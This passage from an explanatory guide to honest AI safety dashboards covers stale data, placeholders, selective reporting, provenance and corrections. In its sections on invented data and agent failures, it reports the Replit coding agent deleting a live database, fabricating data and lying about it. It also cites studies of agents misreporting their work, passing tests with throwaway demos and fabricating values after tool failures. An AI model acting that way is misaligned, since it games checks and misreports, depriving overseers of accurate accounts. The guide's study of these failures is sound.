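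Prometheus can't write that mark while it is switched off. Robust Perception's *How should a monitoring system deal with metrics no longer being there?* explains that only the five-minute rule applies then. Teja (2022), in *Why don't I see gaps in instance vectors*, reported that shutting the server down for less than five minutes left no gap in the graphs, while a longer shutdown did.

Five minutes matters little for a weekly safety test. The greater risk comes from the Pushgateway, an add-on that people use for this kind of work. A weekly test is a batch job that ends before Prometheus can collect its result, so the job sends the result to the Pushgateway, and Prometheus collects it from there. Prometheus' *When to use the Pushgateway* warns that the add-on keeps supplying a result until someone deletes it. The developers considered adding a time limit but decided against it because they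 thought almost all the proposed uses were bad practice.

The times on the figures are misleading too. According to the Pushgateway's documentation, each figure gets the time when Prometheus collected it, not the time when the job sent it. This is because a figure with its original time would disappear from view after five minutes. Suppose the invented company sent its 97% to the Pushgateway on 3 March and the job then stopped running. On 6 April the graph would show an unbroken flat line at 97%, with its newest point dated only seconds or minutes earlier, and most people would think the results had been steady for five weeks.

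The Pushgateway records the time of the last successful delivery as `push_time_seconds`, and an alarm can use it to detect jobs that have stopped. This time isn't fully reliable, because an empty delivery can update it without changing the result. It's safer for the test to send its own finishing time as a separate figure and for the dashboard to show that time beside the score.

People can also mistake a lack of alarms for good news, as happened before the North American blackout of 14 August 2003. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. The rest of the system kept collecting mostly valid data, but the operators received no more alarms and assumed nothing was wrong. For part of the afternoon, some paper charts also drew flat lines at the last valid measurement. When a neighbouring company called about a power line that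 had briefly gone out, the operator dismissed the information. The operators took more than 90 minutes to begin to suspect the alarm system, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report by NERC, the grid's reliability council.

In that time three major lines failed after touching overgrown trees. The blackout that followed affected an estimated 50 million people, according to *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). The alarm failure was one of several causes, and it left the operators less time to act.

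FirstEnergy's technicians had restarted the main server at 15:08, seen the expected programs running and believed they had fixed the problem. But the alarms were still frozen, and the technicians didn't check with the operators. A dashboard's owner can make the same mistake by checking that the export program is running without checking that a new result reaches the page. The alarm for missing results also needs testing, which someone can do by withholding a result from a test copy of the dashboard and seeing whether the alarm goes off.

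### Calculate the longest delay

The owner can add up the delays at each stage to find the greatest age a result should reach. In the invented company's schedule, a result reaches that age when each job just misses the next one. The cache has a stale-if-error of seven days, and its normal limit of ten minutes is too short to matter here.

| Step | Days added | Age of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Grading and review | 1 | 1 day |
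| Wait for the nightly export | Up to 1 | 2 days |
| Wait for the daily build | Up to 1 | 3 days |
| Time on screen before the next weekly result replaces it | 7 | 10 days |
| Cache delivers the old page after an error | Up to 7 | 17 days |

Normally, a result is about three days old when it appears and about ten days old when the next one replaces it, so a reader who visits at a random time would see a result about six and a half days old on average. If the company's server fails just before the new page goes out, the cache can keep serving the old one until the result is about 17 days old. After that, readers get an error.

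The 17-day limit applies only to a failure that the cache covers up. One skipped test also produces a 17-day-old result, even when every computer is working properly, and a skipped test followed by a server failure could produce a 24-day-old result. After a failed export, there is no limit on the result's age, because the daily build keeps giving the page a new date. The calculation still helps detect a failed export, since anyone who knows the schedule can tell that something has gone wrong when a result is more than ten days old. The customer's 35-day-old result would have looked suspicious if the page had shown its test date.

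The table also shows which improvements are worth making. Rebuilding the page every hour would make "Updated" look much more recent but would take less than a day off the maximum. Starting the export as soon as grading ends, and the build as soon as the export ends, would save nearly two days. Testing twice a week would save three and a half days but would double the cost of testing.

The same sum works for indexes that people compile by hand. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the Winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index on 8 November 2025. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the grades on 2 December, when the newest evidence was 24 days old. According to a note on the index's page, the evidence doesn't reflect the releases of Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The evidence was therefore already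 behind the latest model from each of the four companies with the highest grades.

The winter edition then remained the latest until July 2026. Its evidence was 241 days old, or about eight months, by 7 July, when Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the new edition. An index published twice a year can therefore rest on evidence more than six months old, because grading time adds to the gap between editions.

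The delay could have affected the grades. Axios reported that the July reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. Some of those changes may have come before November, but the winter edition couldn't have included any later ones.

The institute gave readers enough information to notice this by publishing the cut-off date, naming the missing models and later adding a link from the old edition to the new one. A company that copies only the letter grades into its own dashboard loses all three, so it should copy the cut-off date with each grade and check for a new edition whenever it rebuilds the page.

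## Separate measured results from demonstration and selected data

Checking versions and delays only helps if somebody tested the system and the page shows an ordinary result of that test. Some figures are demo data (invented, placeholder or hand-picked values that show how a dashboard looks), and others are recordings of old results that a page replays as if they were live. Both have proper uses, and a short label is usually enough to keep them from misleading readers. The labels in this table are for the invented chatbot dashboard.

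| What the page shows | Proper use | Honest label |
|---|---|---|
| Sample values that a designer made up | Sales demonstrations, staff training, testing the layout | "Sample data, not a measurement" |
| A placeholder that the program inserts when a source fails | Keeping the rest of the page working during a fault | "No result: database unavailable since 14:05 on 6 April" |
| A recording of real results | Repeatable demonstrations, or training that keeps customers' live conversations private | "Recording of the 2 March run" |
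| Real results that someone chose because they look good | Deciding which version to release | "Best of 10 runs; the average was 95.5%" |

A screenshot can cut off a label in the corner of a page, so the label should be right next to the figure. It also helps to use sample values that nobody could mistake for real ones, such as a score of 12.34% for a product called Example Bot. PromptFluent's risk score of 67 looks too plausible.

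### How a placeholder reaches a live page

While a page is under development, its database may not exist yet. Programmers often deal with this by catching the error and supplying a stand-in value. On the invented page, the code could look like this:

```
try:
    score = get_latest_score()
except Exception:
    score = 97
```

The program tries to fetch the latest score and uses 97 if that fails for any reason. Suppose the programmer forgets to remove this fallback, and the company later moves its database without updating the address. Every request then fails, but the page shows 97%, a green status and the date of the latest build. Storing an empty value instead of 97 and having the page display "No result" would fix this.

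A default of zero is the best possible score on a counter of successful jailbreaks, though it may look more cautious. Missing replies can inflate a test score in a similar way. Suppose the company sends the chatbot 1,000 jailbreak attempts and an outage leaves 400 of them with blank replies. A blank reply contains nothing harmful, so a careless grader counts it as a refusal. If the chatbot refused 94% of the other 600, the score would be (564 + 400) / 1,000, or 96.4%, and a status that should be amber would be green.

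Some failures don't produce an error for the program to catch. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial database of people for vice presidents at companies of a certain size. The correctly written search returned 28,417 people. With a hyphen instead of a comma in the size range, it returned 160,884, exactly as many as with no size limit. The service had ignored the filter and reported success. Similarly, a dashboard that misspells its filter for the August model could get the average across all models.

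In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) found at least one silent fault of this general kind in 11 of 15 public research APIs. One of their checks changes a filter's value and flags the filter if the count stays the same. It caught 26 of 28 ignored filter names. A dashboard's owner can apply this check by requesting a different model's results and comparing both the score and the number of attempts, since two models may happen to have the same score.

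The risk is greater when an AI agent fetches the data and writes the status line. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools that never returned a usable value. It counted an answer as dishonest if the model stated a value it didn't have or gave a false reason for not answering. When the tool reported an error, the model never answered dishonestly under the main prompt. When the tool reported "ok" but had blanked out the value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest. Requiring the model to write OK or FAILED before its answer cut the rate of dishonest answers across all failure types from 14.1% to 0.87%. Incomplete data seem especially risky. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents that received cut-off but plausible data confidently gave a wrong answer in 38.3% of runs.

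A warning beside a doubtful figure may not stop readers from relying on it. When Dip and colleagues gave agents wrong counts with a warning attached, 70.1% of the final answers were still wrong. When the program running the tools withheld the count, only 1.7% were wrong. Human readers may pay more attention to warnings, but a dashboard that agents also read should remove the doubtful number. The drawback is that the page will show "No result" more often.

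### Documented cases of invented data

The cases from 2025 and 2026 described here involve coding agents and a compliance company. None involves an AI risk dashboard, though a false figure on a company's internal dashboard might never become public.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), the agent ignored instructions not to alter the code, deleted a live database and fabricated data. In a news account in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin also claimed that the agent had created 4,000 fictional users and lied about the results of code tests. Tom's Hardware reported that Lemkin discovered the deletion on the ninth day and then questioned the agent about it.

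The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). Most of the details come from Lemkin, and the agent's later admission that it had lied on purpose is weak evidence about its motives. The recovery is better evidence because it directly contradicted the agent's claim. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, among other changes. Dashboard owners can similarly keep demo data in a database that the live page has no permission to read.

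*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 agent reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged, 69% overstated the agent's success.

*AgentSWE* (2026) describes a case closer to a safety dashboard. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two benchmark tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own records showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four regressions (results that had got worse) in the version it delivered. The false zeros made its work look worse and the omission made it look better, so a reader couldn't have corrected the report by assuming it was too optimistic.

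An agent can also build a convincing demonstration instead of the product. In *Building to the Test* (2026), coding agents that could run the tests sometimes passed them with a throwaway demo, while the software library they were supposed to build was unused or missing. If a company asks an agent for a dashboard and checks only that a score and a green light appear, it could get a page that displays both without a working system to produce them.

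The compliance case is still in dispute. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reported that an anonymous whistleblower had accused Delve, a startup that automates security compliance, of fabricating evidence for its customers' security certifications. The whistleblower, writing as deepdelver in *Delve*, alleges that customers' public "trust pages" listed security measures that nobody had put in place. Delve denied the claims, saying that it supplied standard templates and that independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions. Whether or not the allegations are true, a template line such as "we test every week" is harmless as a starting point but becomes a false statement if a company publishes it without doing the tests.

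### How choosing the best result raises the score

Real results can also mislead if someone publishes only the best ones. Suppose the invented company builds ten versions of its chatbot, each with a true refusal rate of 95.5% on jailbreak attempts. Testing each version with about 430 attempts gives a standard error of one percentage point, so some versions will score above 95.5% by luck and others below. On average, the best of the ten will score about 1.5 points above its true rate, so the company could publish a real result of 97%.

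| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

These values assume independent, normally distributed errors. If every version gets the same prompts, the versions will share some errors and the excess will be smaller.

The effect on a status colour can be large. If the true rate is 94% and the status turns green at 95%, a single test with a standard error of one point wrongly gives green about 16% of the time. Across ten tests, the chance of at least one wrong green is about 82%. The company can remove this bias by testing the winning version again and publishing only the new result. Averaging the two results would remove only half of the bias if both tests are the same size.

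### Llama 4 and the leaderboard dispute

LMArena, now called Arena, is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It uses the votes to calculate a score for each model. On 5 April 2025, Meta announced its model Llama 4 Maverick and cited an LMArena score of 1417. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

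The score put Maverick in second place. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*, researchers noticed the difference when they read Meta's documentation. The entry didn't explicitly break LMArena's rules. A Meta spokesperson said the company experimented with "all types of custom variants". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder (2025).

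Meta had disclosed the difference, but in wording that most readers of the leaderboard would have missed. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported. Meta had denied a separate rumour that it trained the models on test questions.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how often companies privately tested several model variants on LMArena before a release. They identified 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google in samples of the site's comparisons between January and March 2025. Including variants on the vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43.

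*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that two identical copies of a model submitted to LMArena scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference was within the expected statistical noise. That is true, but a company that can submit several copies and publish the best score benefits from this noise.

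The two sides disagreed much more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives two inconsistent figures: about 100 points from ten variants in a summary and about 50 points from twenty in the main text. LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Dividing each gain by the matching value in the table above gives the implied spread of scores.

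| Estimate | Variants | Gain in points | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary | 10 | 100 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | 50 | 27 |
| LMArena | 50 | 11 | 5 |

The dispute therefore depends largely on how widely the variants' scores differ and why. If the scores differ by chance, the winner's score is too high and should fall as new votes come in. If some variants really are better, the winner deserves a higher score, provided the company releases that variant. LMArena's estimate seems more realistic if the differences are due to chance alone, though both sides had an interest in the answer. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, which submits models to the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

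Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, deals with part of the problem. If a score is based on votes cast before the model's release, Arena marks it as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. If a model first becomes public on Arena, its developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Developers can still test several variants anonymously and get the results privately, so readers may not know how many variants a developer tested before a score was published. This now matters for safety ratings as well as popularity because, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena launched an Alignment Index on 8 October 2026. The index covers failures such as unauthorised actions by agents.

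Selection is less of a problem when the publisher discloses it, as OpenAI did by calling the results on its safety evaluations hub a subset. Readers still couldn't tell whether OpenAI had chosen the most important tests or the most flattering ones. A list of the omitted tests, with reasons, would have helped. If a page shows the best of ten runs without saying so, readers don't know that the result was selected.

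### Tests for invented and selected figures

The first test is to cut off the data source. The owner makes a test copy of the dashboard, blocks its connection to the results database, clears the caches and rebuilds the page. An outside customer can't do this alone but can ask to watch it on a video call.

| What the page shows after the cut | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "No result" or an error | The figure depends on the source, as it should |
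| The same figure with its original test date | A stored copy, which is fine if the page says so |
| The same figure with today's date | A stored copy with a misleading date, or a number typed into the code |
| 0%, 100% or some other new figure | A default value |

To tell a stored copy from a typed number, the owner can reconnect the database, change the score in the test copy to 41.3% and rebuild the page. If the page still shows 97%, the figure comes from somewhere other than the database.

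Even with a working connection to the database, the dashboard may be showing sample values rather than measurements. To check, the owner can replace the chatbot on the test copy with a small program that gives 100 prepared answers, 20 of which comply with a jailbreak. The dashboard should then show 80% and change its status. If it still shows 97%, it isn't using the new run. If it shows 100%, the grader missed the harmful answers. If it shows 80% but the status stays green, the colour rule is broken.

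Planted faults can also test whoever reviews the results. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), AI agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Agents were more likely to miss planted defects in runs where they overclaimed than in runs where they opened every file.

Repeated values can reveal a fixed number, but rounding can also make different results look the same. Suppose the chatbot truly refuses 97% of attempts and each weekly test uses 1,000 new ones. Five results in a row would all round to 97% about 11% of the time, so the repetition is only weak evidence of a fixed number. Exactly the same number of refusals in all five tests would happen by chance only about once in 75,000 times, so readers need the counts as well as the percentages. Identical counts can still be genuine measurements if the test reuses the same prompts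 and the model's answers don't vary.

Readers can also use the counts to catch an impossible percentage. A score of 97.0% can't come from 150 attempts, because 145 refusals would give 96.7% and 146 would give 97.3%.

A single figure doesn't show whether it was selected from several runs, so the reader has to ask for the full list, including runs that failed, were abandoned or used versions the company never released. Gaps in the run numbers are worth asking about, as is a bill from the model's provider for far more requests than the listed runs would need. The company can avoid most of these questions by deciding in advance which run counts, for example the first one completed each Monday, and publishing its result whatever the score.

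## Record where each figure came from

A dashboard figure has good provenance if an outsider can trace it to the run that produced it and recompute it without the company's help. The invented page doesn't meet this standard because it has no link to a run. Suppose the company adds a link to a spreadsheet from the 3 March test, which lists 970 refusals, 30 harmful answers and 30 blank replies. The outsider's score will still depend on how they count the blank replies.

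| Treatment of blank replies | Calculation | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 970 / 1,000 | 97.0% | Green |
| Count them as refusals | 1,000 / 1,030 | 97.1% | Green |
| Count them as failures | 970 / 1,030 | 94.2% | Amber |

The 97% on the page could come from leaving out the blanks or from counting them as refusals, and the spreadsheet doesn't show which the company did. The stranger also needs the lineage, the part of provenance that lists each processing step from the run to the screen.

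### The minimum record

| What to record | Why a stranger needs it |
|---|---|
| Tested version: exact model identifier, system prompt, filters and tools | One product name can cover several versions |
| Access route: the provider, reseller or server through which the tester reached the model | The same weights can give different answers on another host |
| Versions of the test and the grader | A new grader can change the score of an unchanged model |
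| Settings, such as reasoning effort and maximum answer length | A short limit can cut an answer off before the harmful part |
| Counts and uncertainty: attempts sent, graded and left out, with the standard error | 97% of 100 attempts is much weaker evidence than 97% of 10,000 |
| Who ran the test, and their relationship to the developer | A company that tests its own product benefits from a high score |
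| The times of the test, the calculation, the page build and the reading | "Updated" could refer to any of the first three |
| Each processing step, with the version of the code | Exclusions, averages and rounding all affect the figure |
| Corrections: old value, new value, date and reason | Other people may have copied the old value |

If nobody knows one of these facts, its field should contain "unknown", because a reader could take an empty field to mean the item doesn't apply.

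The grader is the easiest detail to forget to record. HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions, uses a language model to grade the answers. The Inspect Evals version, *HealthBench*, uses gpt-4o-mini unless the tester chooses another grader. A footnote in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for that model, names GPT-5.4 as the grader for Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a variant for clinicians. Two testers using different graders could therefore get different scores for identical answers, and both could accurately call the result a HealthBench score.

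### The 97% as a graph

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general model of provenance called PROV. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a figure. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity or an entity. PROV connects them with named relations, so the history of the invented 97% would look like this:

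```
97% on the page    wasGeneratedBy     page build, 1 September
page build         used               result file: 97.0%
result file        wasGeneratedBy     calculation, 10 March
calculation        used               1,030 graded replies
calculation        used               rule: leave out blank replies
calculation        wasAssociatedWith  the analyst
graded replies     wasGeneratedBy     grading, 3 March
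grading            used               1,030 replies
grading            used               grader model, version 2
replies            wasGeneratedBy     test run, 3 March
test run           used               chatbot with February snapshot
test run           used               jailbreak set, version 3
test run           wasAssociatedWith  the test engineer
```

The stranger starts with the page and works down the graph to the chatbot. If someone finds a fault in version 2 of the grader, the company can also follow the links upwards from the grader to find every figure that depends on it, and then recalculate those figures.

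PROV doesn't specify which facts about an AI test belong in the graph. A graph with the single line "97% wasGeneratedBy testing" would be valid but almost useless, so a dashboard also needs a format with specific fields for AI tests.

### A shared format for test results

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) propose such a format in *Every Eval Ever* and have built a public collection of results that use it. Each run gets one file, with an optional second file for the individual questions and answers. The fields fall into five blocks.

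The source block records whether someone ran the test or copied the result from a paper or leaderboard. It also has a field for whether the tester was the model's developer, an independent party or the person submitting the record. A dashboard that copies a developer's score should keep this field, because the score still isn't independent.

The model block holds the model's name and the access route, which can be a remote service or software on the tester's own machine. The contributor guide allows names with a date, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and names without one, such as gemini-2.5-pro, so a valid record may not identify the exact snapshot.

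The settings block covers temperature (how randomly the model chooses words), maximum answer length and similar choices. If the contributor doesn't know a setting, the record lists it as missing instead of giving the usual value.

The results block holds the score and what it means. A score of 0.31 is good on a toxicity measure where lower is better, but poor on a coding test where higher is better. The same metric name can also refer to different calculations. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is exp(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction loss and N is a count. Some programs count words and others count tokens, the pieces of words that models process. Batzner and colleagues got 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word for Llama-2-7B on the same text with the same total loss. Someone comparing the two figures might conclude that the model had got much worse.

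The optional file has one line per question, with the prompt, answer, grade and a hash, or fingerprint, of the question and its reference answer. It can reveal faults that don't show up in an average score. Batzner and colleagues reran tests from HELM, Stanford's testing framework, on three older models. For one test, the official run and the new one used the same recipe and random seed and had the same 1,000 item numbers, but the hashes showed that the two runs shared no questions. A newer version of pandas, a widely used data library, had reordered the rows before the program drew its sample.

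On another test, the official answers from a model called Pythia were all empty and had scored zero. The model had written answers, but each began with a line break, and the software was set to discard everything from the first line break onwards. The empty answers were visible in the shared format, but finding the cause required HELM's own detailed files. A dashboard's owner should therefore keep the original logs even after converting them to a standard format.

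### Why incomplete records stay in and old ones stay fixed

By 4 May 2026 the collection had more than 200,000 results from 31 reporting formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The number of models is probably too high, because the list of the most tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet".

Batzner and colleagues require only a few fields because a strict standard would exclude most existing results. More than 98% of the rows in their collection don't identify the service that ran the model. The collection is useful for finding results and noticing disagreements, but an accepted record may lack the details needed to repeat the test.

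For example, two testing programs gave different scores to LLaMA 65B, an older model from Meta. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 63.7 with HELM and 48.8 with the other program. The collection keeps both results and names the program for each. Averaging them would produce a score that neither program gave, and deleting one would hide how much the score depends on the program.

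Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games with the benchmark's standard setup. It scored 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between calls. Both results are real, and the relevant one depends on whether the user's own software also preserves that reasoning. OpenAI's launch post gives the 99.9% in its text and tables and explains the setup in a footnote, so a dashboard that copies the number could easily leave out the setup.

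Once the collection accepts a record, nobody can edit its contents, because that could invalidate analyses that already cite it. To correct an error, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one gets a pointer to it. If the source data were faulty, the maintainers keep the record but mark it as retracted and give a reason. This procedure is still a proposal, and no dispute over contributed data had tested it when Batzner and colleagues described it. The principle is sound for dashboards too, but anyone who copies a record has to check later whether a newer one has replaced it.

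### A filled-in record for the invented chatbot

Here is a shortened record for the 3 March run, with the nested fields written as a simple list. The real format stores the record's creation time in seconds since 1970, which I have replaced with an ordinary date.

```
FIELDS IN THE SHARED FORMAT
source_type              evaluation_run
evaluator_relationship   first_party
model id                 example-co/support-bot-february
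inference_platform       example-host
eval_library             example-tester 1.4
evaluation_name          jailbreak-set-3
temperature              1.0
max_tokens               2000
additional_details       system prompt 4; high effort; no filter;
                         no tools; grader version 2;
                         1,030 sent, 30 blank replies left out
lower_is_better          false
score                    0.970
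standard_error           0.0054
evaluation_timestamp     3 March 2026, 09:00
retrieved_timestamp      10 March 2026, 15:00

FIELDS THE DASHBOARD ADDS
calculated_at            10 March 2026, 14:30
page_built_at            1 September 2026, 02:00
read_at                  the reader's browser supplies this
status_rule              green at 95% or above
calculation_code         revision 7c1e
corrections              none
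```

The company didn't train the underlying model, but it is testing its own chatbot, so "first_party" is the honest choice.

The format has three time fields: the time of the test, the time when somebody created the record, and a separate time for each result, which helps when parts of a run happened on different days. Only the record's creation time is compulsory, and it isn't one of the four times a dashboard needs. The dashboard has to add the times of the page build and the reading. It should also store the time of the calculation in its own field, because the per-result field could also hold a test time.

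The test time can also be wrong. When the program that converts HELM files finds no request times, it fills in the time of the conversion instead. A two-year-old run converted this morning could therefore have today's date as its test date. A dashboard's owner can catch this by looking for records whose test and conversion times are the same or only seconds apart.

### What a fuller checklist adds

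Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combine records from this collection with descriptions of the tests and models. They also drew up a reporting checklist from a review of 52 papers. It goes well beyond a filled-in form:

- For run logging, testers should keep the settings they actually used, including random seeds and tool settings, along with failures and retries. If they departed from the plan, the log should show when and why.
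- For versioning, the test needs numbered releases and a change log, so that readers know which scores they can compare.
- For re-evaluation, the test's owners should decide in advance which events, such as leaked questions or a changed system, would make them reconsider it.

Having a way to publish corrections is also on the checklist. A small company could start with the run log, because it can write a versioning policy later but can't recreate a lost log.

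The public site checks much less than the checklist covers. It flags a result as hard to reproduce if the temperature or maximum answer length is missing or, for AI agents, if the plan or the limits on the agent's work are missing. A result without a flag may still lack the random seed, the hardware and the model's exact snapshot, so it could easily fail the stranger's test.

Even so, Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of about 50,000 combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one of the required settings. For 180 pairs of model and test, the collection had results from both the developer and an outside tester. The outside testers' records included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records included none.

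Part of the gap probably arose when the results were collected. Many came from papers and leaderboards, and a program that copies a table can miss settings described elsewhere in the text. Some models also don't let the user set the temperature. The finding is therefore stronger evidence about what someone gets from the collection than about what testers originally wrote down. Whatever the cause, the missing settings are a problem for a dashboard that takes its figures from the collection.

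They also report that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. This figure needs more caution because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description for the site to import. In the GPT-5 example, documentation was 93% complete for benchmarks with a description and 11% complete for the rest. The low median therefore mostly reflects missing descriptions on the site, and the benchmarks may be well documented elsewhere.

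The comparison across testers is more useful to a dashboard's owner. Of the pairs of model and test, 98.2% had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the site's 5% threshold. For example, Hugging Face gave Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and Arcadia Impact gave it 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same one. An exact model identifier in both records would show whether they had.

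### Public logs and exact code

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does much of this on its benchmarking hub. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes a log with the prompt, answer and score for every question. A reader who doubted DeepSeek R1's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, could check individual answers in the log. This is much better than a link to a methodology page, because the reader can find a grading mistake without repeating the test.

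In February 2025, the code Epoch shared publicly could differ slightly from the code it had run. Internally, Epoch linked each evaluation to the exact git revision, an identifier for one saved state of the code, and planned to make those links public soon. Anyone relying on a particular Epoch result should check whether its log has such a link.

An exact revision doesn't guarantee the same result either. In the HELM case with no questions in common, the recipe was the same but the data library had changed. The record should also list library versions, or the tester can save the whole software environment as one file.

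### Corrections to the GPT-6 Astra card

Developers sometimes find mistakes in results after they publish them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September and has a dated change log at the top. On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench values because the earlier tests were misconfigured. Readers can tell from the log that values copied in the first 19 days may be wrong, and that the revision was due to a testing error rather than a new version of the model.

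The log doesn't contain the old values. A 5 September copy of OpenAI's launch post gave Astra 63.4 on HealthBench Professional, and the corrected card gives 64.7. If the post and the original card used the same settings, the correction added 1.3 points and increased Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol from 2.9 to 4.2. The change is small and in OpenAI's favour, but readers shouldn't need an old copy of a different page to work it out.

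The log also leaves out what the misconfiguration was and whether it could have affected other tests. OpenAI revised only Astra's values. The older models may have had the right settings, but a sentence confirming this would have helped, because the comparison depends on it.

The card does allow a reader to check the last step of the calculation. HealthBench can reward long answers, so OpenAI adjusts the score for length. On HealthBench Professional it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. Astra's unadjusted score was 68.2, and its answers averaged 3,185 characters:

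68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 = 64.7

This matches the published score, which confirms the arithmetic. Checking the 68.2 itself would require the individual answers and their grades.

OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, with a note in the main text. This is better than overwriting the earlier results, because readers can see that the test changed as well as the score. But according to a log entry for 9 September, OpenAI also removed a comparison plot to reduce confusion, so a reader who had cited the plot would have to find an old copy of the page.

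A change log can explain a difference between documents only if someone thought to record it. One of OpenAI's tests measures how often a model attacks a planted target outside its assigned task. The launch post gives GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of 48.2%, while the card gives 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort. The log lists no revision of this figure. The two rates may come from different settings or different ways of counting attacks, and a run identifier beside each figure would make that easy to check.

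For the invented dashboard, a useful correction could be this short:

> 2 September: The score for the 3 March run changed from 97.0% to 94.2%, and the status from green to amber. We had left out 30 blank replies and now count them as failures. No other result used the old rule.

The correction entry gives the old and corrected values, the reason for the change and the extent of the error. The company should put the entry beside the score, because few readers will look for a separate log. It should also keep the original record so that an outsider can recompute both values.

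### When a full log would do harm

There are good reasons not to publish everything. If test questions get into a model's training data, its later scores can rise without the model becoming safer. A log of successful jailbreaks would give attackers prompts to copy. Logs from a customer-service chatbot could also contain names, addresses or account details.

Epoch made readers solve a CAPTCHA before opening its logs, to keep out the automated programs that gather training data. The CAPTCHA is a sensible protection against accidental leaks, but it doesn't stop a person from copying the questions and would be far too weak to protect customers' data. Some testers also put a canary, a unique string of characters, in their files to detect leaks, though it doesn't prevent them. If a model can later reproduce the string, the files were probably in its training data.

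The objection is strong against publishing full logs but much weaker against keeping them. When full release isn't possible, the checklist from Reuel and colleagues allows samples or controlled access, and the company can choose how much to release and to whom.

| What the company releases | What the recipient can check | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Counts, settings and exclusions | The arithmetic and the uncertainty | Very little, unless the settings are secret |
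| One line per attempt, with a code and a grade but no text | The count, the exclusions and changes between runs | Someone may guess the text behind a simple code |
| A sample of prompts and answers | Whether the grader's decisions look reasonable | The company can't use those prompts again as a secret test |
| The full log, under an agreement | Every grade and step | A leak by someone with access |

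If each question's code is an ordinary hash, two testers can confirm that they used the same question without sharing its text. But anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches, so an ordinary hash doesn't reliably hide a short customer message. A hash that also depends on a secret key avoids this problem, though only people with the key can then compare questions.

The invented company could publish the counts, settings and one line per attempt. Outsiders could then recompute the 97% and notice the 30 blank replies. These records wouldn't show whether the grader had mistaken harmful answers for refusals, so an outside auditor would need to read a random sample from the full log. The auditor should choose the sample, since the company could otherwise pick answers its grader got right.

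## Set when a result expires and how its age is shown

Even with a full record of a test, readers can't know how long they can rely on the result. The dashboard's owner has to choose an expiry condition, which is a time limit or event after which the result no longer counts as current.

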